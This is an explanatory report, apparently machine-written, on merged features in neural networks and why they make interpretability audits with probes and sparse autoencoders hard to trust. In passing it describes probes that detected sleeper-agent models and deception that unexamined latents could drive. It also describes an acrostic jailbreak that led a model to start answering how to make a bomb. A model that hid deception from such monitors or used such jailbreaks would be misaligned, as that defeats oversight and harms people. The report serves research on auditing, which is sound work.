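# Merged features in neural networks and the reliability of feature-level audits

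## Features, merged features and audits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they use those representations to compute their outputs. Researchers hope to use it to audit models. An auditor looks for internal units that represent concerning things, such as deceit or fraud, gives each a short label, and judges the model by when those units are active. Many of these units are merged features, which the network computes from several simpler units and which later layers can use in place of those simpler units. Merged features make an audit harder to trust because a short label doesn't specify which parts must be present, and the required parts can change while the label stays the same.

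### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. So when a layer combines three features into one, the three originals usually remain in the stream, and a later layer may use either them or the combined feature.

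The obvious unit to inspect is the single neuron, one number in the vector, and it mostly disappoints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. Researchers have therefore moved to directions, fixed patterns across many neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, the activation vector $h$ is roughly a sum:

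$$h \approx \sum_i x_i d_i$$

Only this last step is linear. The way the network works out $x_i$ from the text can be as complicated as its layers allow.

A vector with $d$ entries has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and networks seem to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that they store the extra features in directions that are only nearly at right angles. These features interfere with one another, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but it represented more than two when they were rare, since rare features are seldom active together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in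 their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models; neurons can respond to unrelated things even where there are no more features than neurons.

If an auditor already knows which property to look for, the simplest tool is a linear probe. This is a classifier trained on activations with known answers, which computes

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

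where $w$ is the direction the probe has learned, $b$ an offset, and $g$ a function that turns the score into a prediction. Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues recount a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe's direction was just the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. But a good probe establishes only that the information is there to read. Later layers may never use it, and the probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the property.

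### Dictionaries

A probe finds what the auditor thought to ask about. A dictionary is meant to find the rest: it is a set of directions fitted to a network's activations so that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ of mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list:

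$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

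The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. Designers usually fix the decoder's columns at length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

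Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of this kind to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and between 512 and 131,072 latents. They point out that the loss doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with a direction. Downstream effects can therefore serve as an independent check on the latents, but nothing in the training pushes a latent to match a unit the network uses. An auditor always needs evidence that a latent, which is part of the auditing tool, corresponds to a feature of the network.

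A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation rather than a state.

### The four steps of a feature-level audit

A feature-level audit draws conclusions about a model from labelled latents or directions and from when they are active. Published audits differ in their details, but most follow the same four steps, and each step rests on a different assumption. Wu and Che (2026) give a recent and fairly cautious example in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They fit one dictionary of 65,536 latents jointly to four open models, label its latents once, and use them to interpret a fifth model.

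1. Fit a dictionary. The auditor records activations at a chosen layer over a large body of text and trains the autoencoder on them. The assumption is that the latents match features of the network and that no important feature is missing. In Wu and Che's dictionaries, between 31% and 53% of the variance in the reference models' activations goes unreconstructed. Barez and colleagues add that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents.

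2. Label the latents. A person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. The assumption is that a phrase drawn from the strongest examples also covers the weaker ones, and goes on covering them on text nobody has looked at. Wu and Che treat every such description as a hypothesis, to check against held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions.

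3. Search or monitor. The auditor picks out the latents whose labels bear on the question and looks for them on test prompts, or sets an alarm on them in a deployed model. The assumption is that a latent is active when the property is present and silent when it is absent, and that the labels were good enough to find all the relevant latents in the first place.

4. Draw a conclusion. Here the assumption is about effects: an active latent must change what the model does in the way its label suggests, and silence must mean that the model is not doing the thing at all.

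Most of the danger lies in the last step. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that has just fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples). The team examines the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malice, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour, and declares the model safer. But latents with harmless-sounding labels, which the team never examined, could still be driving the deception. Wu and Che guard against the opposite error of reading too much into a latent's activity. Their encoder runs on the reference models, so activity alone is not evidence about the model under audit. They count an active latent as evidence only if the audited model's own decoder gives it weight, it tracks the behaviour in question, or changing it changes the behaviour.

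### Merged features

A merged feature is a feature that a network computes from several earlier features, called its constituents, and that later layers use in their place. The two basic forms are conjunctions, which are active only when all their constituents are present, and unions, which are active when any constituent is present. A unit that sums its inputs and fires above a threshold can compute either form. With a high threshold, it fires only when every constituent is present. With a low threshold, one constituent is enough, and with a threshold in between, the unit might need two out of three.

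A union can join unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires on A or B, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. A network trained to predict the next token therefore does better with a neuron that combines two unrelated features than with one that tracks a single feature. This is a calculation about one neuron, not a measurement on a real model, but it shows that a union can form even when its features have nothing in common that a label could describe.

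An auditor of a model that screens incoming messages might find a feature and label it "credential phishing", meaning an attempt to trick someone into giving up login details. The feature summarises three constituents: an urgent tone, a request for login details, and an unknown sender. If it is a conjunction, it will not activate on a calm message from a stranger who asks for a password. If it is a union, it will activate on a colleague's hurried note about lunch. In both cases the label fits the most obvious phishing messages equally well, and those are the messages an auditor sees when looking at the strongest examples.

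The literature also uses "merging" in another sense. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes "feature merging" in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where repeated factorisation of neuron activity combines narrow features into broader ones. The features for Monday to Sunday share a core set of neurons that encodes the idea of a day, with further neurons for weekday or weekend and for each particular day. This merging happens in the analysis, as the researchers move to a coarser level of description, whereas a merged feature in this report's sense is one the network itself computes and uses. Faults in dictionaries, known as absorption and hedging, can also create or hide apparent merges.

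### Drift, and two faults that resemble it

Even a correct label can become outdated if the feature it describes changes. This change can happen in any of three places, or in more than one at once.

- Trigger drift is a change in which inputs activate the feature. After further training, the phishing feature might respond to any request for login details, however calm and whoever sent it.
- Direction drift is a change in the direction in which the network writes the feature. The same messages activate it and later layers respond as before, but a probe or latent aimed along the old direction picks up a weaker signal.
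- Use drift is a change in what later layers do when the feature is active. The feature still fires on phishing messages, along the same direction, but where it once led to a warning it now leads to a helpful reply.

Studies of training give reason to expect such changes. Barez and colleagues report that feature directions keep moving for some time after the features have acquired a stable meaning. They also report that networks repurpose existing parts. For example, attention heads that at first continue repeated sequences can later carry a summary of the current task. These changes can make labels unreliable when auditors assign them once and reuse them. Wu and Che treat a feature's identity, including what activates it, as fixed across models, but measure its "use" again for each new model. By "use" they mean how strongly and in which direction the feature appears in the new model's activations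 at one layer. Refitting those directions accounts for direction drift but not for trigger drift. It also misses use drift in the sense above, because an auditor can see what later layers do with a feature only by intervening on it.

A single drift score can hide these differences. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a latent's drift during fine-tuning as the average size of the change in its value, compared with the original model on the same text. Trigger drift and direction drift both raise this score, so the score alone can't show which occurred. Use drift may not change the score at all, because the activations at the measured layer can stay the same while the layers above change.

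Two other faults can look like drift. In one, the label was wrong from the start. Suppose the phishing feature had always responded to messages that mention banks, and the auditor's examples happened to be bank fraud. The model has not changed when someone finds the error, and a better set of test messages would have exposed it when the feature was first labeled.

The other fault is a stale dictionary, one fitted to an earlier version of the model and applied to a later one. This is a common research design. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, takes autoencoders trained on a Gemma model with about a billion parameters and applies them to copies fine-tuned on four tasks. Because the autoencoders stay fixed, any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model, but this does not show that a latent's label is still accurate. Barez and colleagues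 warn that probes and autoencoders trained at one point in training degrade at another, because the later model may organise its activations differently. If a latent stops activating, the feature may have gone, or it may have moved to a direction the old dictionary does not cover. A feature that the model has newly acquired may have no latent.

### Whether features are real units

All of this assumes that there are features to find, and researchers disagree about that. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of "feature" without settling on one. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are made of features or features are only a convenient description. However, similar latents appear in separately trained models, which they take as a sign that features have some existence beyond the individual model. Barez and colleagues require features to be causally relevant,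 meaning that a feature's activity must predict a concept and also affect how the model expresses it. They do not require features to be straight directions, because some concepts seem to lie along curves or surfaces in the activations.

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is more sceptical. It accepts the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions, but questions the strong claim that they represent nearly all features this way. It also questions the assumption that each direction has a meaning one could state in isolation. A loop counter, for example, has a definite function in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of texts that activate such a feature would reveal little. Similarly, a chess player can know how a knight moves without any explicit record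 of the rule. On this view, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that use may vary with context.

An audit can report that a model has a phishing feature by relying on only the weak claim and evidence about that feature. Reporting that the model has no such feature requires something close to the strong claim, because if the model held its knowledge of phishing in some other form, the audit would find no latent for it.

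The essay illustrates the dispute over merged features with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a large enough dictionary might still learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. The latent for red triangles would then look like a conjunction even if the network never computed one. Reconstruction cannot show whether it did, because six directions and nine can rebuild the same activations. The evidence has to come from whether later layers respond to a separate signal for red triangles or continue to use colour and shape separately.

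## How networks build merged features and reuse them

### The smallest merged feature

A network needs very little machinery to build a separate signal for a combination. Suppose two earlier features have the values $a$ and $b$, each 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A single ReLU unit then computes "A and B":

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

One feature alone brings the sum to zero, so the unit outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. In a transformer, the unit's input weights read $a$ and $b$ from the residual stream, and its output weights add $m$ times a new direction to the stream. A later layer can then read the combination from that direction.

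Without the offset of 1, the same unit computes a union, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ is positive whenever at least one feature is present. It outputs 2 when both are present, but a network can correct this by subtracting the conjunction, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 1 whether one or both features are present.

For the phishing feature, let $u$ stand for the urgent tone, $r$ for the request for login details and $s$ for the unknown sender. The offset alone determines how many of them must be present for the unit to activate.

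| Constituents present | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+r+s)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+r+s-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+r+s-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three units are most active on a stranger's urgent request for a password, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their strongest examples.

Real features also vary in strength. Suppose a message from a colleague asks for login details and is so urgent that $u = 2$. Then $u + r + s - 2 = 1$, and the supposed conjunction fires at its normal strength although the sender is known. Superposition adds a smaller problem, because interference from unrelated features might produce $s = 0.2$ for a known sender and make the unit fire weakly on an ordinary urgent request. A higher offset and a larger output weight can prevent this. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+r+s-2.5)$ still outputs 1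 when all three features are fully present, but it outputs 0 when only two are fully present and interference is at most 0.5. However, it also still outputs 1 for the colleague's message.

### One unit per combination, or separate parts

A network can represent combinations of features without a separate unit for each one. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of four colours and four shapes. A network could use sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, or eight units in a compositional code, where the "red" and "circle" units are active together for a red circle.

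The compositional code needs far fewer units. If the objects also come in four sizes, it needs twelve, while a code with one unit per combination needs 64. It can also represent a red circle before the network has processed one. The advantage of one unit per combination is that the next layer can select specific combinations directly. Olah points out that a later neuron could fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles, if it gives positive weight to the units for the first two combinations.

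No weighting of separate colour and shape units can do this. A neuron that fires when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$ would need

$$w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{circle}} > \theta, \qquad w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{triangle}} > \theta$$

$$w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{triangle}} \le \theta, \qquad w_{\text{white}} + w_{\text{circle}} \le \theta$$

Adding the two inequalities in each row gives the same sum of four weights on the left. That sum would have to be both greater than $2\theta$ and no greater than $2\theta$, which is impossible.

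The same problem comes up with messages. A model might need to warn about a stranger who asks for login details and about a "colleague" who asks for gift cards, a common form of impersonation. It shouldn't warn about a stranger who advertises gift cards or a colleague who shares a login page. The network can't make that decision in one step from separate features for sender and request. It first has to build an intermediate unit, a merged feature such as "stranger asks for login details".

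Separate units also lose track of what belongs with what. If a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, the active units are red, blue, circle and square, and a blue circle with a red square would activate the same four. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the point with a duck and a capybara: if a network simply adds the two vectors, a duck perched on a capybara looks the same as a capybara perched on a duck. One remedy they survey is to multiply each vector by its own matrix before adding, so that

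$$r = Ax + By$$

and the order of $x$ and $y$ makes a difference. Attention does something similar when it copies information from one token position to another. The same concept may then have two directions, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the copy from an earlier one. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical probe for toxic text that learns only the copied direction. It predicts toxicity well, but removing that direction might do little if the next word depends mostly on the other one. They offer this as a plausible scenario and not as a finding about real models. If it does happen, "requests login details" could be two constituents, and a merged feature might read only one.

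Probes can also fail to distinguish the two codes. Olah notes that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on the code with one unit per coloured shape, because it can add up the units for red shapes. He doesn't think such a network should count as having a "red" feature. Similarly, a probe for "unknown sender" can succeed even if the network represents unknown senders only inside merged features.

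The two codes are extremes. Because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly, we would expect a network to keep most features separate and build units only for combinations useful enough to justify a dedicated unit.

### Why training favours summaries

A combination of features is worth merging when it recurs often and several later computations need it. If a warning, a refusal to open a link and a cautious tone all depend on whether a message is phishing, a network without a merged phishing feature has to detect phishing three times. Each copy uses weights and has to be learned separately. With a merged feature, every example that involves any of the three responses helps train the same unit.

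Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied the benefit of summaries in an artificial task where they could count the training examples exactly. Their Random Hierarchy Model is a grammar that starts from one of $n_c$ class labels. Each label expands into one of $m$ strings of $s$ symbols. Every symbol then expands in the same way into lower-level symbols, which after $L$ levels gives an input of $d = s^L$ symbols. The network receives only this input and must predict the label.

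The $m$ strings from the same symbol are synonyms. In a grammar for messages, "urgency" might expand into "act now" or "final notice", while "phishing" might expand into "urgency, login request" or "prize, login request". Each symbol is thus a union of conjunctions, because any of its $m$ strings can represent it, but all $s$ parts of that string must be present in the right order. No string belongs to two symbols, so the label is never ambiguous.

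The efficient way to solve the task is to replace each string with the symbol it came from. This shortens the input by a factor of $s$, and after $L$ rounds only the label is left. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of different depths and recorded how many examples they needed for the test error to fall below a tenth of the error from guessing. For networks deeper than $L$ layers, the number was

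$$P^* \simeq n_c m^L$$

when $m$ is large. Since $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, $P^*$ is a power of $d$. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, whose number is

$$P_{\max} = n_c m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

and grows exponentially with $d$. In one of their settings, with $n_c = m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, the first formula gives 4,096 examples and the second about 16.8 million. Depth alone was not enough, however. Deep networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained in a "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move and the network learns no new features, also needed exponentially many examples.

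A network can use the class labels to work out which strings are synonyms, without being told. Because the researchers draw the grammar's rules at random, a given string appears more often in some classes than in others. Synonyms share a parent symbol, so they also share these class frequencies. The network can therefore group strings by how they correlate with the label, if it has enough examples to measure the correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of this signal as $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$, where $v$ is the number of symbols at each level. With $P$ training examples, the relative sampling noise is about $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which matches the experiments. When the researchers altered the grammar to remove these correlations, even deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible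 inputs.

To see whether the networks really merged synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much layer $k$ changes when every level-$l$ string in the input gives way to a random synonym:

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

Here $f_k$ is the layer's activation vector, $P_l x$ is the input after the swap, and $y$ is a different input. A value of 0 means that swapping synonyms doesn't change the layer's activations. With enough training data, swaps at level 1 stopped affecting the network from layer 2 onwards, swaps at level 2 from layer 3, and so on. Although the merges build up layer by layer, the network became invariant to swaps at every level at the same training-set size.

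This is strong evidence that later layers use a summary in place of its parts. Once a layer has the same activations for "act now" and "final notice", no later layer can recover which one was in the input. In a transformer, however, the residual stream can carry the original wording past the merge.

The result also shows a second way a network can form a union of unrelated features, besides the one in Bricken and colleagues' toy neuron. Here, strings merge because they predict the same label. In a real mail filter, a foreign currency symbol and a misspelt bank name could end up in one feature just because both correlate with fraud in the training data.

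In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that, under mild conditions on the grammar, a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn the task from $O(m^{(1+o(1))L})$ examples, where the $o(1)$ term becomes negligible for large problems. Their proof requires the label to correlate with the lower-level parts, so that the first layers can learn before the later ones are useful. It also requires each layer to learn features that the next can build on. These features don't have to be the grammar's own symbols. The exact rules generally can't be identified from inputs and labels alone, and the paper shows that proxies are good enough. A network can therefore merge features successfully even if its intermediate units don't match anyone's description of the task.

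Both results concern data that is hierarchical by design. The proof also assumes a network whose layout matches the grammar and which learns one layer at a time, unlike most networks in use. Cagnetta and colleagues tried their formula on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With $L = 3$ and $m$ between 5 and 15, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to what modern networks need. This is encouraging, but they chose the values of $m$ and $L$ as reasonable guesses, and such loose guesses make a match easier to get. Finding out whether language models build merged features requires looking inside them.

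### Chunks in recurrent networks and language models

Psychologists call it "chunking" when people group recurring items and treat them as one. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked for something similar in neural networks. The simplest network they studied was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. It had 12 hidden units and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where the word ABCD appeared among runs of the letter E.

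Wu and colleagues sorted each unit's activity into a few levels, which turned every hidden state into a string of 12 digits. In their example, A, B, C and D each had one characteristic string, while E had many. A lookup table from strings to letters worked perfectly on test data. They then "grafted" states, overwriting the network's hidden state with one recorded elsewhere. When they inserted the state for A, B or C and fed in the next letter of the word, the network predicted the letter after that.

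This shows that the state records how far into the word the network is, but not that the network has a single unit for ABCD. A recurrent network of this kind predicts from only its hidden state and the current input, so replacing the whole state will almost certainly change the prediction.

In their transfer test, Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then on a new word, ABCDLMN, made from parts of the old ones. One network got no help, and its performance suffered. In the other, whenever D came up, the researchers inserted the state that normally follows J and K, so that the network would continue with L. This network predicted the new sequence more accurately, while changing only its inputs didn't help. Some of the gain comes from the researchers supplying the right continuation. Still, the unaided network already had a state for "LMN comes next"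 and didn't use it for the new word, so a network can have a good summary and not apply it where it would be useful.

Wu and colleagues averaged the activations of the language model Llama 3 8B at the last token of a word such as "cheesecake". They kept the neurons whose values stayed close to that average and used the resulting pattern to detect the word in new text, which worked in every layer with few false alarms. The patterns for "cheesecake", "cheese" and "cake" were distinct. Forcing the neurons into one of these patterns pushed the model to write about that word, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid it.

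The patterns affect what the model does, but they may not be merged features. The researchers chose the words in advance and collected every neuron that behaved consistently, so a pattern for "cheesecake" could be one new signal or several older signals that always occur together. Overwriting the whole pattern at once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Groups of neurons

The weekday groups in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* raise the same difficulty. Its method writes a table of neuron activations $A$ as a product of two smaller tables:

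$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and $Y$ records how strongly each group contributes at each token. The researchers choose the number of columns, $k$, and repeat the factorisation with smaller values of $k$ until the groups for single days merge into one group for "day of week".

Since this merging happens in the analysis, the hierarchy needs independent support. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* provides some with an experiment on GPT-2 Large. The researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified the neurons that all seven days share. This raised the score of every day's name as the next token by between 4.7 and 6.0 on the model's raw output scale. When they amplified the neurons specific to one day, that day's score rose by between 0.5 and 4.5, and nearly all the others fell.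 The exceptions were neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday's score and Saturday's raising Sunday's.

The shared neurons are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the weekday experiment found that they have the broad effect a "day" feature should have. Like a union, they are also active for any of the seven days. But the experiment doesn't show that the network computes "day" from Monday, Tuesday and the rest. The evidence fits the opposite order at least as well, in which the network starts with a general "day" signal and other neurons add the particular day. Suppressing the signals for individual days in an earlier layer should weaken "day" only if the network computes it from them. The experiment amplified neurons within a layer and measured only the final output, so it can't show which order is right.

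### Words built from several tokens

Detokenisation, in which a language model reassembles words from their pieces, is the clearest case of a network building a summary and one of the most routine. Models often have to do this because tokenisers keep common words whole but split rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) calls it a core process in language models and describes the result as a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve it in more than one layer. It remained unclear which components combine the vectors.

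Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested whether Llama 2 7B rebuilds words that have been split into pieces. They took 8,933 English words that the model's tokeniser treats as single tokens and fed each one in as two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They then measured the cosine similarity, late in the network, between the activations at the last piece and those for the intact word. A similarity near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word.

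The score also predicted the model's behaviour. In the fifth of cases with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same after the split word as after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. In one failure, "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d". The model hadn't combined the two pieces, and its likely continuations included "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

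Busigin and Pinter then paired successes with failures that shared one piece. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece, "or", but the model rebuilt the first well (0.91) and the second badly (0.48). "Folder" and "food" share their first piece, "fo", and scored 0.94 and 0.51. They had more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. In each pair, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word.

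When the first pieces differed, copying the attention output at Layer 1 (the model's second layer, since numbering starts at 0) closed 53% of the gap. When the first piece was the same, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output in that layer closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the position of the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

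Busigin and Pinter found that copying attention has a much larger effect when the pieces make up a word than when they are only neighbouring words in a phrase. They compared split words with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a version of their measure that applies to both. Copying attention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases. The large effect therefore can't be explained just by attention carrying information from earlier words.

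The combination is less tidy than $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up from zero, the score climbed smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined as the output was scaled up further. Attention's contribution was also spread over several heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. One head closed 17% of the gap, another two together closed 7%, and all three together closed 39%, more than the sum of those effects. A test that removes one component at a time could easily underestimate such a mechanism.

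This evidence meets most of the definition of a merged feature. The network computes something that neither piece contains, and its later predictions go wrong when the computation fails. The summary may also replace the pieces. Busigin and Pinter cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers. The main limitation is that every word in the experiment also exists as a single token, so the model already had a representation for the combined pieces to match. The study leaves out words that are always split into several tokens, which have no such representation. The merged features that matter to an audit, such as phishing, have no ready-made token either.

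### "Harmful request" features

The closest published case to the phishing feature comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, arrives at its answers. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which can write to several later layers. They then estimated how strongly each latent affects the others, both on particular prompts and on average across many texts.

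In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Neither ingredient alone is a reason to refuse, so the model has to represent the danger of the conjunction.

Across many prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found two connected kinds of latent. Specific latents respond to a particular danger, such as backdoors in computer systems, and are active mostly on ordinary text. They feed general latents, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a person is talking to an AI assistant. The general latents feed others that lead to a refusal. On this description, "harmful request" is a union of many specific harms, combined with the condition that somebody is asking for help. In 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen latents, rather than a single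 unit, consistently influenced refusals, and they fell loosely into groups by meaning.

The best evidence that later layers depend on the combination comes from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it stopped. Just after it spelled the word, latents for bombs and for how-to requests were active, but the latents for harmful requests were mostly inactive. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model hadn't combined the bomb and the how-to request into "make a bomb". They switched on a latent for that combination at ten times the strength it later reached on its own. The "harmful request" latents became active, and the model could refuse at once. Switching on latents for the word "bomb" instead,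 at a range of strengths, never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%.

In this case the merged signal did something that one of its constituents couldn't do alone, as one would expect if later layers use the combination. This goes beyond showing that the parts occur together. However, the result comes from a single prompt and a strong intervention, at ten times the usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their transcoder only approximates the model. They found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

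It is much less certain when the general features formed. The opening summary of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports evidence that the model constructs a general "harmful requests" feature during fine-tuning, out of features for specific harms learned in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). The body of the paper calls the results "suggestive of the hypothesis". This more careful wording is right, because the researchers didn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They point out that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal latents. But a dictionary can learn only from the text it is trained on, and if that text includes few conversations in which an assistant refuses, the latents will be missing even when the model has the features.

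Some evidence also counts against a sharp divide. A LessWrong post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, reports that models refuse some harmful requests before any safety fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the direction that controls refusal in the fine-tuned model also controlled it in the base model. These two models may have seen conversations with AI assistants during pretraining, and the author acknowledges in the comments that little is known about their data. But Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, also refused 13% of harmful requests in the post's tests. A model can refuse without having a general feature for harmful requests, so this doesn't refute Lindsey and colleagues, but it does make it plausible that fine-tuning strengthened a merge that began in pretraining.

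## Merges made by the dictionary instead of the network

The "make a bomb" latent in Lindsey and colleagues' study belongs to a transcoder, and both transcoders and autoencoders can merge features that the network represents separately. Training penalizes them for activating many latents, and representing a frequent combination of features with one latent instead of several reduces that penalty. So an auditor who finds a latent for "credential phishing" can't assume that the network has a phishing feature.

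### Why one joint latent is cheaper than two

Suppose a network represents urgency and login requests along two perpendicular unit vectors, $d_u$ and $d_r$. A message has both features at strength 1, so its activation vector is $d_u + d_r$. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature sets both latents to 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a joint latent uses the direction $(d_u + d_r)/\sqrt{2}$, since its directions must also have length one, and sets that latent to $\sqrt{2}$, giving a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the joint latent gives the lower loss. With all three phishing constituents, the penalties are 3 for separate latents and about 1.73 for a joint one. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest latents have no L1 penalty, but a joint latent still takes up one of the $k$ places, while separate latents for two features take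 up two.

The saving depends on the separate latents staying silent when the joint one is active. The encoder can arrange this with three units:

$$z_u = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - r), \qquad z_r = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - u), \qquad z_{ur} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u + r - 1)$$

An urgent message with no login request activates only $z_u$, and a message with both features activates only $z_{ur}$. Apart from its scale, $z_{ur}$ is the unit a network would use to compute the conjunction, but here the autoencoder computes it from activations in which the two features were still separate. The examples that activate it most strongly would look the same in either case.

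A joint latent works less well when the features' relative strength varies, because it always adds them in the same ratio. If $u = 1$ and $r = 2$, its best reconstruction alone is 1.5 for both, with a squared error of 0.5. We therefore expect joint latents mostly for features that occur together in steady proportions, or in dictionaries large enough to have latents for several proportions.

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the same incentive can leave rare features with no latent at all. For example, a dictionary might have room for only three latents, while the network represents urgency, login requests and, much more rarely, gift-card requests. A gift-card latent removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ whenever the feature occurs. A joint latent for urgent login requests reduces the loss by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$,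 whenever that combination occurs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, using the third latent for the combination lowers the total loss more if the combination is more than about 15 times as common as gift-card requests. The audit would then report a merged feature that the network doesn't have and miss the gift-card feature.

### Composed latents and feature splitting

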